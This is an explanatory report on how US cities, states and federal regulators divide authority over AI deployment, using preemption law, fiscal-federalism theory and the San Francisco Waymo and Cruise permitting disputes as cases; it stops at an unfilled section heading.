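# Which level of government weighs which AI harms: city, state and national decisions on deployment

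## How authority over AI is divided among cities, states and national governments

In the United States, city councils, state agencies and national regulators all make deployment decisions about artificial intelligence (AI). They can allow, restrict or forbid the use of an AI system in their territory or by their own agencies, or set conditions on it, and they often decide differently about the same system. A common explanation is that local governments focus on harms that fall heavily on a few people nearby, such as taxi drivers, while higher levels of government focus on benefits spread thinly over everyone. Testing that explanation requires knowing what legal powers each government has, because a city that doesn't restrict driverless cars may be content with them or may lack the authority to restrict them.

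When a passenger books a driverless taxi on Market Street in downtown San Francisco, three governments have a role in the ride.

The design of the car is a national matter. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, writes the standards for parts such as seat belts, mirrors and steering columns, and can require a manufacturer to recall a vehicle. It wrote many of those standards with a human driver in mind, so a company that wants to leave out the steering wheel needs an exemption. An exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025). In July 2026 Zoox, Amazon's driverless car company, won the first exemption that allows a firm to charge for rides in a car with no steering wheel (Popa, *Zoox wins first US approval to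 charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*, 2026).

In California, the state issues the permits that companies need to carry passengers in driverless cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles regulates the cars' testing and deployment, and its Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. According to the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency's *Autonomous Vehicles (AVs) Policy*, the state decides how many cars a company runs and where, and the city "cannot revoke or limit those permits".

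That leaves San Francisco with a small but real authority over the use of the kerb. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began carrying passengers on Market Street in August 2025. Under the terms in the City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Announces Next Phase of Waymo Operations on Market Street*, the company agreed to use up to seven loading zones and to stay away between 6 and 9 a.m. and between 4 and 7 p.m. In *Market Street update*, the transport agency's director, Julie Kirschbaum, told the taxi trade that new signs would allow three minutes for loading passengers.

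NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0 Best Practices for State Legislatures* describes the traditional division of power over cars, in which the national agency regulates vehicles and their equipment while states regulate the human driver and most other aspects of operation. This division predates driverless cars and fits them badly, because their driver is part of the equipment. The Department of Transportation responded by urging states to leave safety design and performance to it alone. By June 2025, 34 states had passed some kind of legislation on automated vehicles.

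### Where a city's power comes from

American states have a general power to regulate for public health, safety and welfare, known as the police power. The national government has no equivalent and must base each law on a power listed in the Constitution. In *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025), David Rubenstein argues that most regulation of AI will fall comfortably within the states' power. He adds that states may act when Congress does nothing, because only an existing federal law can displace state law. This matters for AI because Congress has passed little legislation on it.

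Cities have no such starting power. The Constitution does not mention them, and each one is legally a creation of its state. Judge John F. Dillon concluded from this in the late nineteenth century that a city has only the powers its state has expressly given it and those indispensable to its purposes. Under this principle, known as Dillon's Rule, a council could keep delivery robots off its pavements only if a state statute authorised it to do so.

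Home rule is a state's grant of power to cities to legislate on local matters without specific permission. States began adopting it at the end of the nineteenth century because Dillon's Rule, which presumes that cities lack any power the state has not granted them, left them so little room to act. In *The Troubling Turn in State Preemption*, Briffault, Davidson and colleagues (2017) distinguish two powers that home rule can include. At least forty states grant cities a significant amount of "initiative", the power to legislate without specific permission, but only about fifteen grant any "immunity", which protects local laws from being overridden by the state legislature. A typical American city can therefore pass an AI law without the state's permission, but the legislature can later override it.

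Some states limit the legislature's power to override city law. Colorado's constitution lets city ordinances on local and municipal matters supersede conflicting state law, and courts in some other states ask whether an overriding statute addresses a statewide concern. Where home rule comes with no such protection, the legislature only has to make clear that it is overriding local law.

Whether a state is classed as home rule or Dillon's Rule is a poor guide to what its cities can do about a particular technology. Bauer, Funk and colleagues, researchers at the National League of Cities, classed 28 states as home rule, four as Dillon's Rule and the other 18, including California, as mixed or unclear. They also looked at who could regulate sidewalk delivery robots as of September 2023. West Virginia and Louisiana are both on their home rule list, but West Virginia's legislature had left cities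 no authority over the robots, while Louisiana allowed a local government to ban them if it judged that public safety required it.

States have respectable reasons for overriding cities, including the need for uniform rules and the need to address spillovers, the effects of one government's decision on people outside its borders. Briffault and colleagues concede this, and mention fights over exclusionary zoning, in which a locality's land-use rules keep outsiders from moving in. They complain, however, that legislatures increasingly override cities over plain political disagreement. They write as advocates for progressive cities, so the complaint may deserve somewhat less weight, but their account of the law does not depend on it.

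### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. Congress can displace a state's law under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". A state can displace a city's law because the state created the city and has control over it. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a guide for members of Congress, describes the forms that national preemption takes.

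Express preemption is the easiest kind to recognise, because the statute itself forbids the lower government to act. The national vehicle safety statute bars states from enforcing motor vehicle safety standards that differ from the federal ones. The bar applies only where a federal standard exists, and as of July 2025 NHTSA had finalised one rule written for automated vehicles, on protecting occupants in a crash. States have therefore had a lot of room to regulate these vehicles, though new national standards for driving software could take much of it away.

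Field preemption needs no such wording. Courts infer it when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly, or the national interest in it is so dominant, that there is no room even for local laws that agree with the national ones. The Supreme Court applied it to aircraft noise in *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973), striking down a California city's night curfew on jets.

Under conflict preemption, a state law gives way when no one could obey both it and national law. The Supreme Court's example is a national law that forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law that forbids the sale of those with less than 8%. Courts also find a conflict where a firm could obey both laws but the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. This obstacle test is more flexible and can reach further than the words of a statute. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000),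 the Court held that federal car safety rules displaced damages claims against a carmaker, even though the statute's express preemption clause did not cover such claims. Judges sometimes start by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police power, but Adkins and colleagues describe the Supreme Court's use of this presumption as inconsistent.

A higher government's law can also leave lower governments some authority over the same subject. A floor sets a minimum that lower governments may exceed, while a ceiling forbids them to go further. The national minimum wage is a floor, and a number of cities have set higher ones. By 2017, however, at least 25 states had barred their cities from setting a minimum wage for private employers, so the state minimum is also a ceiling for those cities. Firms that operate nationally tend to prefer ceilings, since a floor can leave them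 with a patchwork of differing state or local rules to meet at once.

Cities occasionally benefit from being creations of the state. Congress often adds a savings clause to a statute to protect certain state laws from preemption, and some of these clauses mention only a "State". The Supreme Court has twice held, in cases on pesticides and tow trucks, that such a clause also protected city ordinances. It reasoned that states are free to exercise their powers through local governments.

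Even where Congress has passed no law, courts may strike down state or local laws that discriminate against out-of-state business, burden interstate trade excessively, or try to control conduct elsewhere. This doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, is based on Congress's constitutional power over commerce between the states. The Supreme Court has narrowed it in recent years, as David Rubenstein points out, so a state AI law that treats local and out-of-state firms alike has a fair chance of surviving a challenge.

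### Three instruments, and how much power a city has over each

A city's authority over AI is strongest when it regulates its own departments. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to ban its police and other local agencies from using facial recognition, software that compares an image of a face with stored images to identify or verify a person. The GovLab's *What does AI Localism look like in action* (2022) cites the ban as a leading example of city action on AI. Such a ban covers the city's own staff and purchases, and some state constitutions protect a city's decisions about its personnel and internal structure from state override. That protection is limited, and Bauer and colleagues counted 17 states with laws regulating municipal use of facial recognition as of September 2023. A ban on use by city departments also applies only to them, so shops in the city can still scan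 faces.

Regulating private firms is harder for a city because it relies on police power that the state has delegated and can withdraw. New York City's law on hiring software relies on this power, as did Pittsburgh's handling of delivery robots, in a small way. Pennsylvania's legislature allowed robots the size of a small refrigerator to use the sidewalks, classed them as pedestrians and barred local governments from most regulation of them. Pittsburgh responded with a six-month pilot in two neighbourhoods in 2021, overseen by a committee of residents and other interested parties. The city wanted to learn enough to write whatever local policy the state still allowed before large numbers of robots arrived.

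Refusing a permit is the bluntest form of control because it stops a service from starting. The law determines which government has that power. California's state government holds it for driverless taxis on public roads, so San Francisco could not keep Waymo off its streets. But the city owns its airport, so it could set terms there much as a landlord would, or refuse Waymo altogether. Briffault and colleagues call this "proprietary" authority, and it also covers a city's contracts, leases and services. The airport used it in stages, requiring Waymo to test first with a trained specialist behind the wheel, then with Waymo employees and airport staff as passengers. In January 2026, SFO (2026) announced that paying customers could ride, with pick-ups and drop-offs at the rental car centre, which travellers reach by the airport's people mover.

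### Privacy localism and AI localism

The older of two recurring names for city action in the literature is "privacy localism", which the legal scholar Ira Rubinstein coined in *Privacy Localism* (2018) for local control over the collection, use and disclosure of city residents' personal data. He focused on Seattle and New York City, and counted more than fifteen cities with ordinances requiring the police to publish how they meant to use surveillance equipment. In his account, cities were filling gaps left by national and state law, which gave people little protection from government surveillance in public places, and by privacy statutes, which did not apply to city agencies' records.

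Rubinstein considered the objection that cities sit at the bottom of the hierarchy of government and mostly lack the staff and expertise to regulate technology. He replied that they have ample power over their own police and data, and that preemption, which he thought more likely to come from the state than from Congress, is less of an obstacle than sceptics suppose. This argument is persuasive for city agencies, but it does not apply to private companies, which his definition leaves out.

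"AI localism" is a broader term that covers almost anything local decision-makers do about AI in their area, from laws and task forces to software that a city builds for itself. It came from *Realizing the Potential of AI Localism* (2020), by Stefaan Verhulst, who co-founded the GovLab, a research centre at New York University, and Mona Sloane, who was a fellow there. They observed that national strategies concentrated on dominance in AI, while cities were regulating its uses. In *Announcing AI Localism* (2020), the GovLab based its case on "immediacy and proximity", arguing that officials who work within a small area understand the tradeoffs there better. Verhulst later developed the argument with Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, in *AI Localism*, where they presented local deliberation as an alternative to a global citizens' assembly on the technology.

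The GovLab warned in a 2022 article that local governance of AI is not necessarily good governance. Its example was Toronto, where a plan for Sidewalk Labs to gather data on a waterfront district through sensors and cameras collapsed in May 2020, after residents could not get clear answers about who would use the data and for what. The article also described national policy as a necessary complement to what cities do. Proximity to a problem may help a city decide well, but it does not give the city the authority to decide. San Francisco's transport officials may understand better than anyone how driverless taxis affect bus lanes at rush hour, but California law gives the permit decision to the state.

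## Why different levels of government weigh the same harm differently

San Francisco and California could disagree about driverless taxis even if they had the same legal powers and information, because they answer to different voters. The common explanation is that local governments focus on concentrated harms, while higher levels of government focus on diffuse benefits. This combines two ideas that are easier to test separately. The first is that a government counts its own residents' gains and losses and ignores effects on people elsewhere. The second is that a small group with a lot at stake lobbies harder than a large group whose members each have little at stake.

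### Boundaries and organised groups

Economists have studied the boundary problem mostly through public services. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, give the example of a park that people from the next town also visit. The town that pays for the park ignores the visitors' enjoyment, so it spends less on parks than would be best for the two towns together. Harms cross borders too, and a town may welcome a factory that pollutes the river for everyone downstream. A government that counts only its own residents can therefore be too permissive when the harms fall elsewhere, or too strict when the benefits do.

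The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when lobbying succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. The temptation grows with the size of the group. Olson concluded that small groups with large stakes tend to get more than their share of political attention. A large group usually organises only if it can offer its members something outsiders don't get, such as a union's legal help.

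The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), classified policies by who gains as well as who pays.

| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Costs concentrated | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| Costs diffuse | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

In interest-group politics, two organised sides oppose each other, as when taxi drivers and a driverless taxi company fight over a permit. In client politics, an organised group gains a benefit, such as a tax break for a data centre, at everyone else's expense. In entrepreneurial politics, a rule such as a compulsory audit of hiring software protects a large public at the expense of a few firms. Wilson thought that such rules depended on a policy entrepreneur, a politician or campaigner who rouses the public. Majoritarian politics covers policies that both burden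 and benefit nearly everyone, so organised groups have little reason to get involved.

Neither Olson's nor Wilson's argument implies that organised groups are stronger in a city hall than in a state capitol, but the common explanation depends on some such difference. James Madison gave one reason for it in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), arguing that a larger republic contains more factions, so any one of them finds it harder to get its way. Drivers who can swing a council election may have little influence statewide. But a group that can afford only one lobbyist will achieve more by sending that person to the state capitol than to a hundred council meetings, which favours companies and statewide unions at the state level.

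Even without lobbying, city voters might put extra weight on the drivers' losses. Agrawal and colleagues cite the economist Mark Pauly's argument that well-off people may care mainly about the poor who live near them, whose circumstances they regularly see.

### A rule for approval, with invented numbers

Both ideas fit into a simple rule. A government approves a deployment if

Σ w(b − c) > 0

where the sum runs over its residents, b is a resident's benefit, c is the same resident's cost, and w is the political weight that the government gives that resident. The boundary determines who is in the sum. Organisation affects w, which is 1 for everybody if all residents count equally.

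Suppose, using invented numbers, that driverless taxis would cost a city's 1,000 taxi drivers $60 million a year, or $60,000 each. The taxis would be worth $40 million to 400,000 riders in the city, or $100 each, and $50 million to five million people elsewhere in the state, or $10 each.

With equal weights, the city's sum in millions is 40 − 60 = −20, so the city refuses. The state's sum is 40 + 50 − 60 = 30, so the state approves. Both count the drivers' loss in full, but the state also counts the gain to people whom the city left out.

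If the drivers form a union with an office in the state capital, and this doubles their weight there, the state's sum becomes 40 + 50 − (2 × 60) = −30, and the state refuses too. It would refuse at any weight above 1.5.

Organisation can also favour approval. The example leaves out the company, which in Olson's terms is the best-organised party, since a group with only one member cannot leave the work to others. If the company ran a campaign that raised the riders' weight in the city above 1.5, the city would approve.

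A payment could also settle the disagreement. If people elsewhere in the state paid the city more than $20 million but less than $50 million, both sides would come out ahead. Agrawal and colleagues describe models in which voluntary transfers between communities solve the spillover problem, but they treat these models as exceptions. The usual remedy in the economics literature is a grant from the central government that grows with the size of the spillover. A state could do something similar for AI by compensating the drivers and leaving the decision to the city.

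The rule can explain any decision if analysts choose the weights afterward to fit it, so the weights need separate evidence, such as lobbying records, testimony or campaign donations. Governments may also disagree about the size of b and c. A city's transport department hears about each blocked bus lane, while a state agency may see only statewide totals. Some agencies ignore a harm because they have no legal power to consider it. A vehicle safety regulator that never mentions taxi drivers' incomes may have no mandate to protect them.

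### Oates's decentralisation theorem

Economists also have a reason, unrelated to lobbying, for leaving some decisions to cities. Wallace Oates set it out in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972) as the decentralisation theorem. Suppose a public service benefits only the people in the place that provides it, and local and central governments can provide it at the same cost. If each local government chooses the best level of service for its own residents, the result is at least as efficient as any single level a central government could impose everywhere. *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation* (Lipatov and Weichenrieder, 2016) summarises the conditions as the absence of spillovers and economies of scale. The theorem also compares local choice only with a uniform central rule.

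Another invented example illustrates the theorem. A state has to limit the number of driverless taxis in two cities. One is an old port with narrow streets and good buses, where 100 cars would be best. The other has wide roads and few buses, and 500 would be best there. Each city loses one unit of welfare for every 100 cars the limit is above or below its ideal. If the cities set their own limits, neither loses anything. Under a statewide limit of 300, each loses two units, and no other single limit would bring the total loss below four.

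Spillovers can reverse this result. Suppose cars from the newer city also drive into the port, and the port loses three units for every 100 of these cars beyond the first 300. If the newer city sets its own limit of 500, the port loses six units, which is worse than the total loss of four under the statewide limit. But the state could reduce the total loss to two by setting a limit of 100 for the port and 300 for the newer city.

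Oates (2002) explained in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* that central governments seldom tailor policy to local preferences, because they find it hard to know what people in each place want and face political pressure to treat every place equally. He therefore preferred to give each function to the lowest level of government whose territory contains both its benefits and its costs. He called this a guideline and said it covers regulation as well as spending.

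Besley and Coate, in *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, drop the assumption that a central government must treat districts uniformly. Without it, the usual disadvantages of central control disappear if governments are benevolent, so the case for local control has to rest on politics. In one version of their model, a randomly chosen representative sets spending for two districts. The representative favours the home district and, when there are no spillovers, gives the other district nothing. Legislators from rural districts could similarly give little weight to what happens on a city's streets, since they would not have to drive on them, and the state would then apply the approval rule with a low w for city residents.

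Some evidence suggests that local governments respond to what residents want. Agrawal and colleagues review studies of Bolivia and Norway, where local spending followed local demand more closely after reforms gave localities more say over how they spent central grants. These studies concern budgets, though, and a council voting on AI may be less informed than one voting on a road.

### Competition, exported rules and state laboratories

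Competition for investment can make a local government more permissive than a higher one. If the driverless taxi company offered to build a depot worth $25 million a year to the city's residents, the city's net benefit would rise from −$20 million to $5 million a year, and it would approve. A neighbouring city might then make the company a better offer. The state would count the depot's benefits whichever city got it, so it would have less reason to be lenient. Critics of decentralisation fear a race to the bottom, in which governments keep weakening their rules to attract firms.

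The evidence for a race to the bottom was thin when Oates reviewed it in 2002. The Reagan administration had handed some environmental responsibilities to the states in the 1980s, and none of the studies that followed found lower spending on pollution control or a dirtier environment. Some found signs of a race to the top. In a simulation of regional governments competing over taxes on capital, the typical loss was about 3% of the revenue raised. Voters can see pollution more easily than bias in a hiring tool, so the environmental findings may not carry over to AI.

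Large markets can have the opposite effect by spreading strict rules to other states. A firm that sells nationally may find it cheaper to meet the strictest state's standard everywhere than to make two versions of a product, so the strict state in effect decides for the others. California set the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, recount that carmakers asked for national standards only once New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own rules. The industry had found that it could manage two standards, but not more. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules on vehicle pollution but let California seek a waiver.

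Small states can also provoke national action. Vermont passed a law in 2014 that required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed an act that replaced it with a much weaker national standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins attribute the speed to the weak scientific case for the labels and to the prospect of other states copying Vermont, since about half the states had similar proposals pending.

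The best-known argument for letting states differ is that they can experiment. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a "laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country. Rubenstein, the legal scholar who defends states' authority over AI, adds that states can experiment at the same time, so everyone learns sooner what works and for whom.

Susan Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, doubted that politicians would experiment much, because those who want to keep their seats have reason to avoid policies that might fail. They also have a reason to wait, because a state can leave the burden of experimenting to others and then copy whatever succeeds. Andrews (2015) describes work on this by Steven Callander of Stanford.

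The early record on AI supports both sides. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws on AI, according to a count that Fu and Phillips-Robins cite. But much of this activity was politically safe. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child abuse material or other sexual images made without consent, and sixteen set up bodies to study AI in government and society. Riskier proposals fared worse. Colorado passed a broad law and later delayed it, and the governors of California and Virginia vetoed ambitious bills.

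States are also less independent than the word "laboratory" suggests. Rubenstein acknowledges that national interest groups promote model bills wherever they have allies, and that views on regulation often differ more by party than by state. One working group on AI includes over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states. If party largely determines how officials weigh a harm, the level of government may matter much less than the common explanation implies.

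### Who should govern AI models, and who their uses

Writers on AI policy mostly agree that states should regulate how people use AI within their borders, but they disagree about whether states should regulate the development of large general-purpose models.

Fu and Phillips-Robins would let the states regulate most uses of AI, from mortgage screening to self-driving cars, because states know their local markets. They would have the national government regulate model development. Their reasons closely follow Oates's conditions. Models are fairly uniform products that are expensive to develop but cheap to supply to each additional customer, so conflicting state requirements would waste large economies of scale. The national government can also recruit experts on biological weapons and other security risks more easily than fifty states can. But in September 2025 they saw no need for Congress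 to displace state AI laws wholesale, because most of those laws dealt with specific uses.

In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Kevin Frazier uses constitutional principles to reach a similar division of authority. He argues that a state's authority ends at its border, however large its economy. A farmer can build separate pig pens to satisfy California's rules on pork, but an AI company cannot afford to train a separate model for each state. If California regulates training, people in every other state get the resulting model, even though they can't vote in California. This is the boundary problem again, because California's legislators count the safety of Californians but ignore delays for Texans.

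His argument is strongest against rules that change how a company trains a model. It is much weaker against requirements to publish a safety plan or report an incident, which a company can meet without training a model twice. The state bills on advanced models that Fu and Phillips-Robins examined mostly imposed these milder requirements.

Lax rules in one state can also harm people in others. If a model from such a state helped someone to make a pathogen, the victims could live anywhere. Frazier treats this danger as a reason for exclusive national authority, but a national rule can't protect anyone until it exists. He maintains that Congress's failure to act does not entitle states to regulate a national matter. Rubenstein holds the opposite view, which the law of preemption favours.

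Rubenstein also defends the states on political grounds. Americans don't agree on what a national AI policy should aim for, and until they do, divided authority prevents any one institution from settling the question alone. He cites California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large models that the governor vetoed in 2024. Because the bill had a real chance of becoming law, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had to take a position, and they opposed it after saying they supported government oversight in general. He concedes that differing rules are expensive, especially for small companies, and that people in states with less expertise may have weaker protection. His case for letting states act while Congress does not is convincing, but it is less convincing for rules that reach people in other states, because those people lose the choice that federalism should give them.

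Development and use are also hard to separate. Colorado's law put duties on developers as well as on the businesses that use their systems. A driverless car company might change its software to satisfy one state and then install the same version in every car it runs.

Data centres are a physical example of the boundary problem. In The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, David Beier, a former domestic policy adviser to Vice President Al Gore, proposes that the national government lead on security while state and local governments keep their authority over data centres. The centres use a lot of electricity and water, and state utility commissions have decades of experience with both, which is a good argument for state authority. Oates's guideline supports Beier's proposal less well, because the noise and the strain on the water supply are local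 while the people who use the AI may live anywhere. A county that considered only its own residents might refuse too many data centres, or accept too many if it badly wanted the tax revenue.

### How each level uses AI itself

Governments also use AI, so they have their own interest in how it is regulated. In *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, Dedyaev (2026) compared thirty government AI systems, ten from each level. He classed a system as "control" if it mainly helped officials detect violations, monitor people or restrict access to benefits, and as "support" if it mainly helped them provide services or make decisions without penalties.

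| Level | Control | Support | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| State | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| City | 2 | 8 | 0 |

The national examples include facial recognition at the border and software that looks for tax fraud. The city examples include a tool that checks building plans in Seattle and a chatbot for residents of Midland. Dedyaev concludes that the level of government shapes the purpose of AI, and that money, technology and policy area do not fully explain the difference.

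The cases are too few and too unevenly sorted to support that conclusion. Dedyaev chose them to illustrate patterns and does not present them as representative. He counts the Postal Service's parcel-tracking system as control, but if it were counted as support, support would lead control by five to four among the national examples. Two of the state examples are laws regulating AI, not systems that a state uses. The state examples also include two county programmes and a facial recognition network run by a downtown authority in Lakeland, Florida, while the city examples include a county prosecutor's office in Pennsylvania. Unlike cities, the national government also guards the border and runs the armed forces. A better test would compare one task, such as detecting benefit fraud, at all three levels.

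The study contains little about how governments regulate private companies, but it draws attention to an organised group that is easy to miss when applying the approval rule. When a council votes on facial recognition, its own police department may have the most to lose.

### Predictions for the cases

If each government mainly weighs the effects within its own boundaries, we should expect a city and a higher government to disagree when a large share of the benefits or costs falls outside the city, and to mostly agree when nearly all of them fall inside it. We should expect them to disagree about driverless taxis, because the companies' investors and most of their future riders live elsewhere. When the harms fall outside the city but the benefits stay inside it, the higher government should be stricter. A long dispute over a system that affected only the city's residents would be evidence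 against this explanation.

If lobbying by organised groups shapes how governments weigh harms, a state should become more protective of taxi drivers once they organise in its capital, and more lenient towards hiring software once vendors and employers organise there. States restricting a system that no organised group opposed would be evidence against this explanation, as would cities regularly overriding well-organised local groups.

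The common hypothesis makes the more specific claim that cities act mainly on concentrated harms, such as lost jobs and blocked streets. City bans on facial recognition and New York City's law on hiring software are hard to explain this way, because surveillance and biased screening can affect very large numbers of people. A defender could reply that a wrongful arrest falls heavily on one person, so it matters which harms officials cited when they voted. If cities took the lead on diffuse harms while states or Congress protected organised groups, the hypothesis fails as a general account, even if boundaries and lobbying explain each decision.

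The rival explanations predict other patterns. If party matters most, a city and a state run by the same party should agree, and states run by different parties should disagree about the same harm. If competition for investment matters most, cities trying to attract AI companies should approve their systems even when the local groups that stand to lose are organised. If a large state's rules spread because of the size of its market, firms should adopt that state's requirements nationwide without Congress ordering them to.

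Many cities lack the power to restrict an AI system, so their formal objections, lawsuits and conditions on the use of city property are a better guide to how they weigh a harm than their laws are.

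## How national and state regulators approve driverless cars

San Francisco had no authority to refuse Waymo a permit, so it took its objections to the state commission that did, and then to court. It lost both times, partly because no regulator in the approval process is responsible for weighing all of the city's concerns. Each agency examines only certain risks, using certain evidence, and some risks fall outside every agency's review.

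### What each regulator asks for

Most driverless taxis need no permission from the national government. In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet NHTSA's standards, and Waymo's Jaguars, which still have steering wheels and pedals, meet them as other Jaguars do. A company needs NHTSA's approval beforehand only if it wants an exemption from the standards, as Zoox did. The agency's main powers over driving software apply once the cars are on the road.

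A 2021 NHTSA order requires companies to report a crash if the automation was running within 30 seconds of it. At first the order covered any physical contact, so companies reported contact with small road debris and a parking gate arm, according to *Rise of the machines* (2026), a study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the threshold closer to what drivers report to the police. But no national rule requires companies to report how far their cars drive, and without the mileage nobody can calculate a crash rate.

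If crash reports point to a defect, NHTSA can require a recall, which for a driverless car may mean only a software update. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign seconds after a rounding error shut down its driving system. The recall covered three vehicles, and NHTSA accepted the company's corrected code as sufficient, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded more harshly. It took away the company's permit and returned it the next year on condition that a safety driver sat in the car.

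Congress could shift power from the DMV to NHTSA. California can judge driving software because NHTSA has set no standard for it. The SELF DRIVE Act, which the House passed in 2017 and the Senate never voted on, would have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of highly automated vehicles, even where NHTSA had set no standard. States would have kept control of registration, insurance and traffic law. The bill would also have raised the cap on exemptions in steps from 2,500 vehicles a year to 100,000. The limits on state regulation and the exemption cap are the provisions to check in the driverless vehicle bills of 2026. A ban on state performance rules would threaten the DMV's permit but change little for cities, which already have little authority.

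California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive on the state's roads without a person at the wheel. The manufacturer specifies the conditions in which the car can operate, including streets, speeds and weather. The DMV issues a permit if satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury, and it must approve any later expansion of the area. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a company must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies for commercial deployment. It must also prepare a "safety case", a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

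To charge for driverless rides, a company needs a further permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates it as a charter carrier. The company must show that it has a DMV permit and insurance, and that a representative car has operated on California roads for at least 30 days. It must also submit a passenger safety plan explaining how riders will find the right car and reach a human being, and how staff will respond if someone threatens a rider. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) lists four goals for the programme: passenger safety, access for all Californians including disabled people, better transport in poorer communities, and lower emissions. Three of the four are diffuse benefits, which the common explanation associates with higher governments. They have little effect on individual permit decisions, though, because the commission set no targets for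 them and a company doesn't have to show that it will meet them.

In August 2026, CPUC staff approved Waymo's expansion into more of northern and southern California. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, that taxi drivers would lose work, and that local governments should have a say. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), signed by CPUC manager Huneycutt, placed all three objections outside the CPUC's review. It left safe operation on the road to the DMV, and taxi drivers' lost work and local control to a separate policy proceeding.

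When California issues a permit for a driverless taxi, no official in the process considers taxi drivers' incomes. The people who designed the process may have given drivers little weight, but the permits are not evidence that they did.

### The vote of August 2023

Waymo applied in December 2022 to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, filed the city's first formal objection, *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023), which highlighted the request for "a fleet of unlimited size". The city sought limits rather than a ban. It asked the CPUC to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, to let the fleet grow in fixed steps, and to publish performance data for 30 days before each expansion. In later comments, SFMTA and its partner agencies wrote that they shared the commission's hope that automated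 driving might one day make the streets safer.

The city's evidence came largely from 911 calls and complaints. People had reported driverless cars that stopped in traffic for a few minutes to several hours, often downtown or on streets with buses and cycle lanes. Officials thought the true number was much higher, since many stops happened late at night when few people were about. They acknowledged, as a weakness in their case, that most of the incidents did not involve Waymo. The city couldn't tell whether Waymo was driving better than its competitors or just driving less, because the relevant data was blacked out in the public versions of the companies' operating reports.

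By the summer, San Francisco had also reported incidents in which Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews. The California Public Utilities Commission agreed that such incidents were hazards, but called the city's reports "anecdotes" and found them too weak a basis for changing its decision. It would not limit the fleet's size or operating hours, because the DMV had approved driving throughout the city at all times of day and had the authority to decide whether the cars could drive safely.

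Waymo's application drew 38 letters of support, one protest and two letters of concern. The protest and both letters of concern came from public transport bodies and their trade association, and none came from a taxi drivers' group. This is some evidence against the idea that organised local losers drive city opposition, although an experienced lobbyist would have known that the CPUC could not consider lost jobs and might have chosen not to file. Many supporters were also local, including San Francisco's chamber of commerce and its restaurant association. Several were organisations for blind or disabled people, some of whom stand to gain far more from a driverless taxi than the average rider does. The benefits were therefore less diffuse, and the beneficiaries better organised, than the common explanation implies.

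On 10 August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let Waymo and its rival Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) explains that both companies could already offer such rides at any hour, as long as they were free. The vote mattered because a company that can't charge for rides has little reason to run many of them.

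The commission also reminded cities that they could issue traffic tickets (Los Angeles Times, 2023). San Francisco replied that it lacked the tools to enforce the vehicle code against these cars, which have no driver for police to ticket.

### Cruise loses its permits

Within days of the vote, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal powers at the time were to suspend or revoke a permit. It thought both too drastic and instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

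On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw the victim into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved off and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, amid claims that the company had misled officials by pausing the video of the crash before the dragging began. Under the CPUC's rules, a DMV suspension also automatically suspends permission to carry passengers. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors eventually stopped funding the service.

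San Francisco had asked for slower growth and had been right to worry about Cruise. But the stalled cars had only led Cruise to agree to halve its fleet, and it lost its permits only after a serious injury and a dispute over its honesty. The collision also provided little evidence about Waymo, which used different software and whose permit the city was about to challenge in court.

### Why the city lost in court

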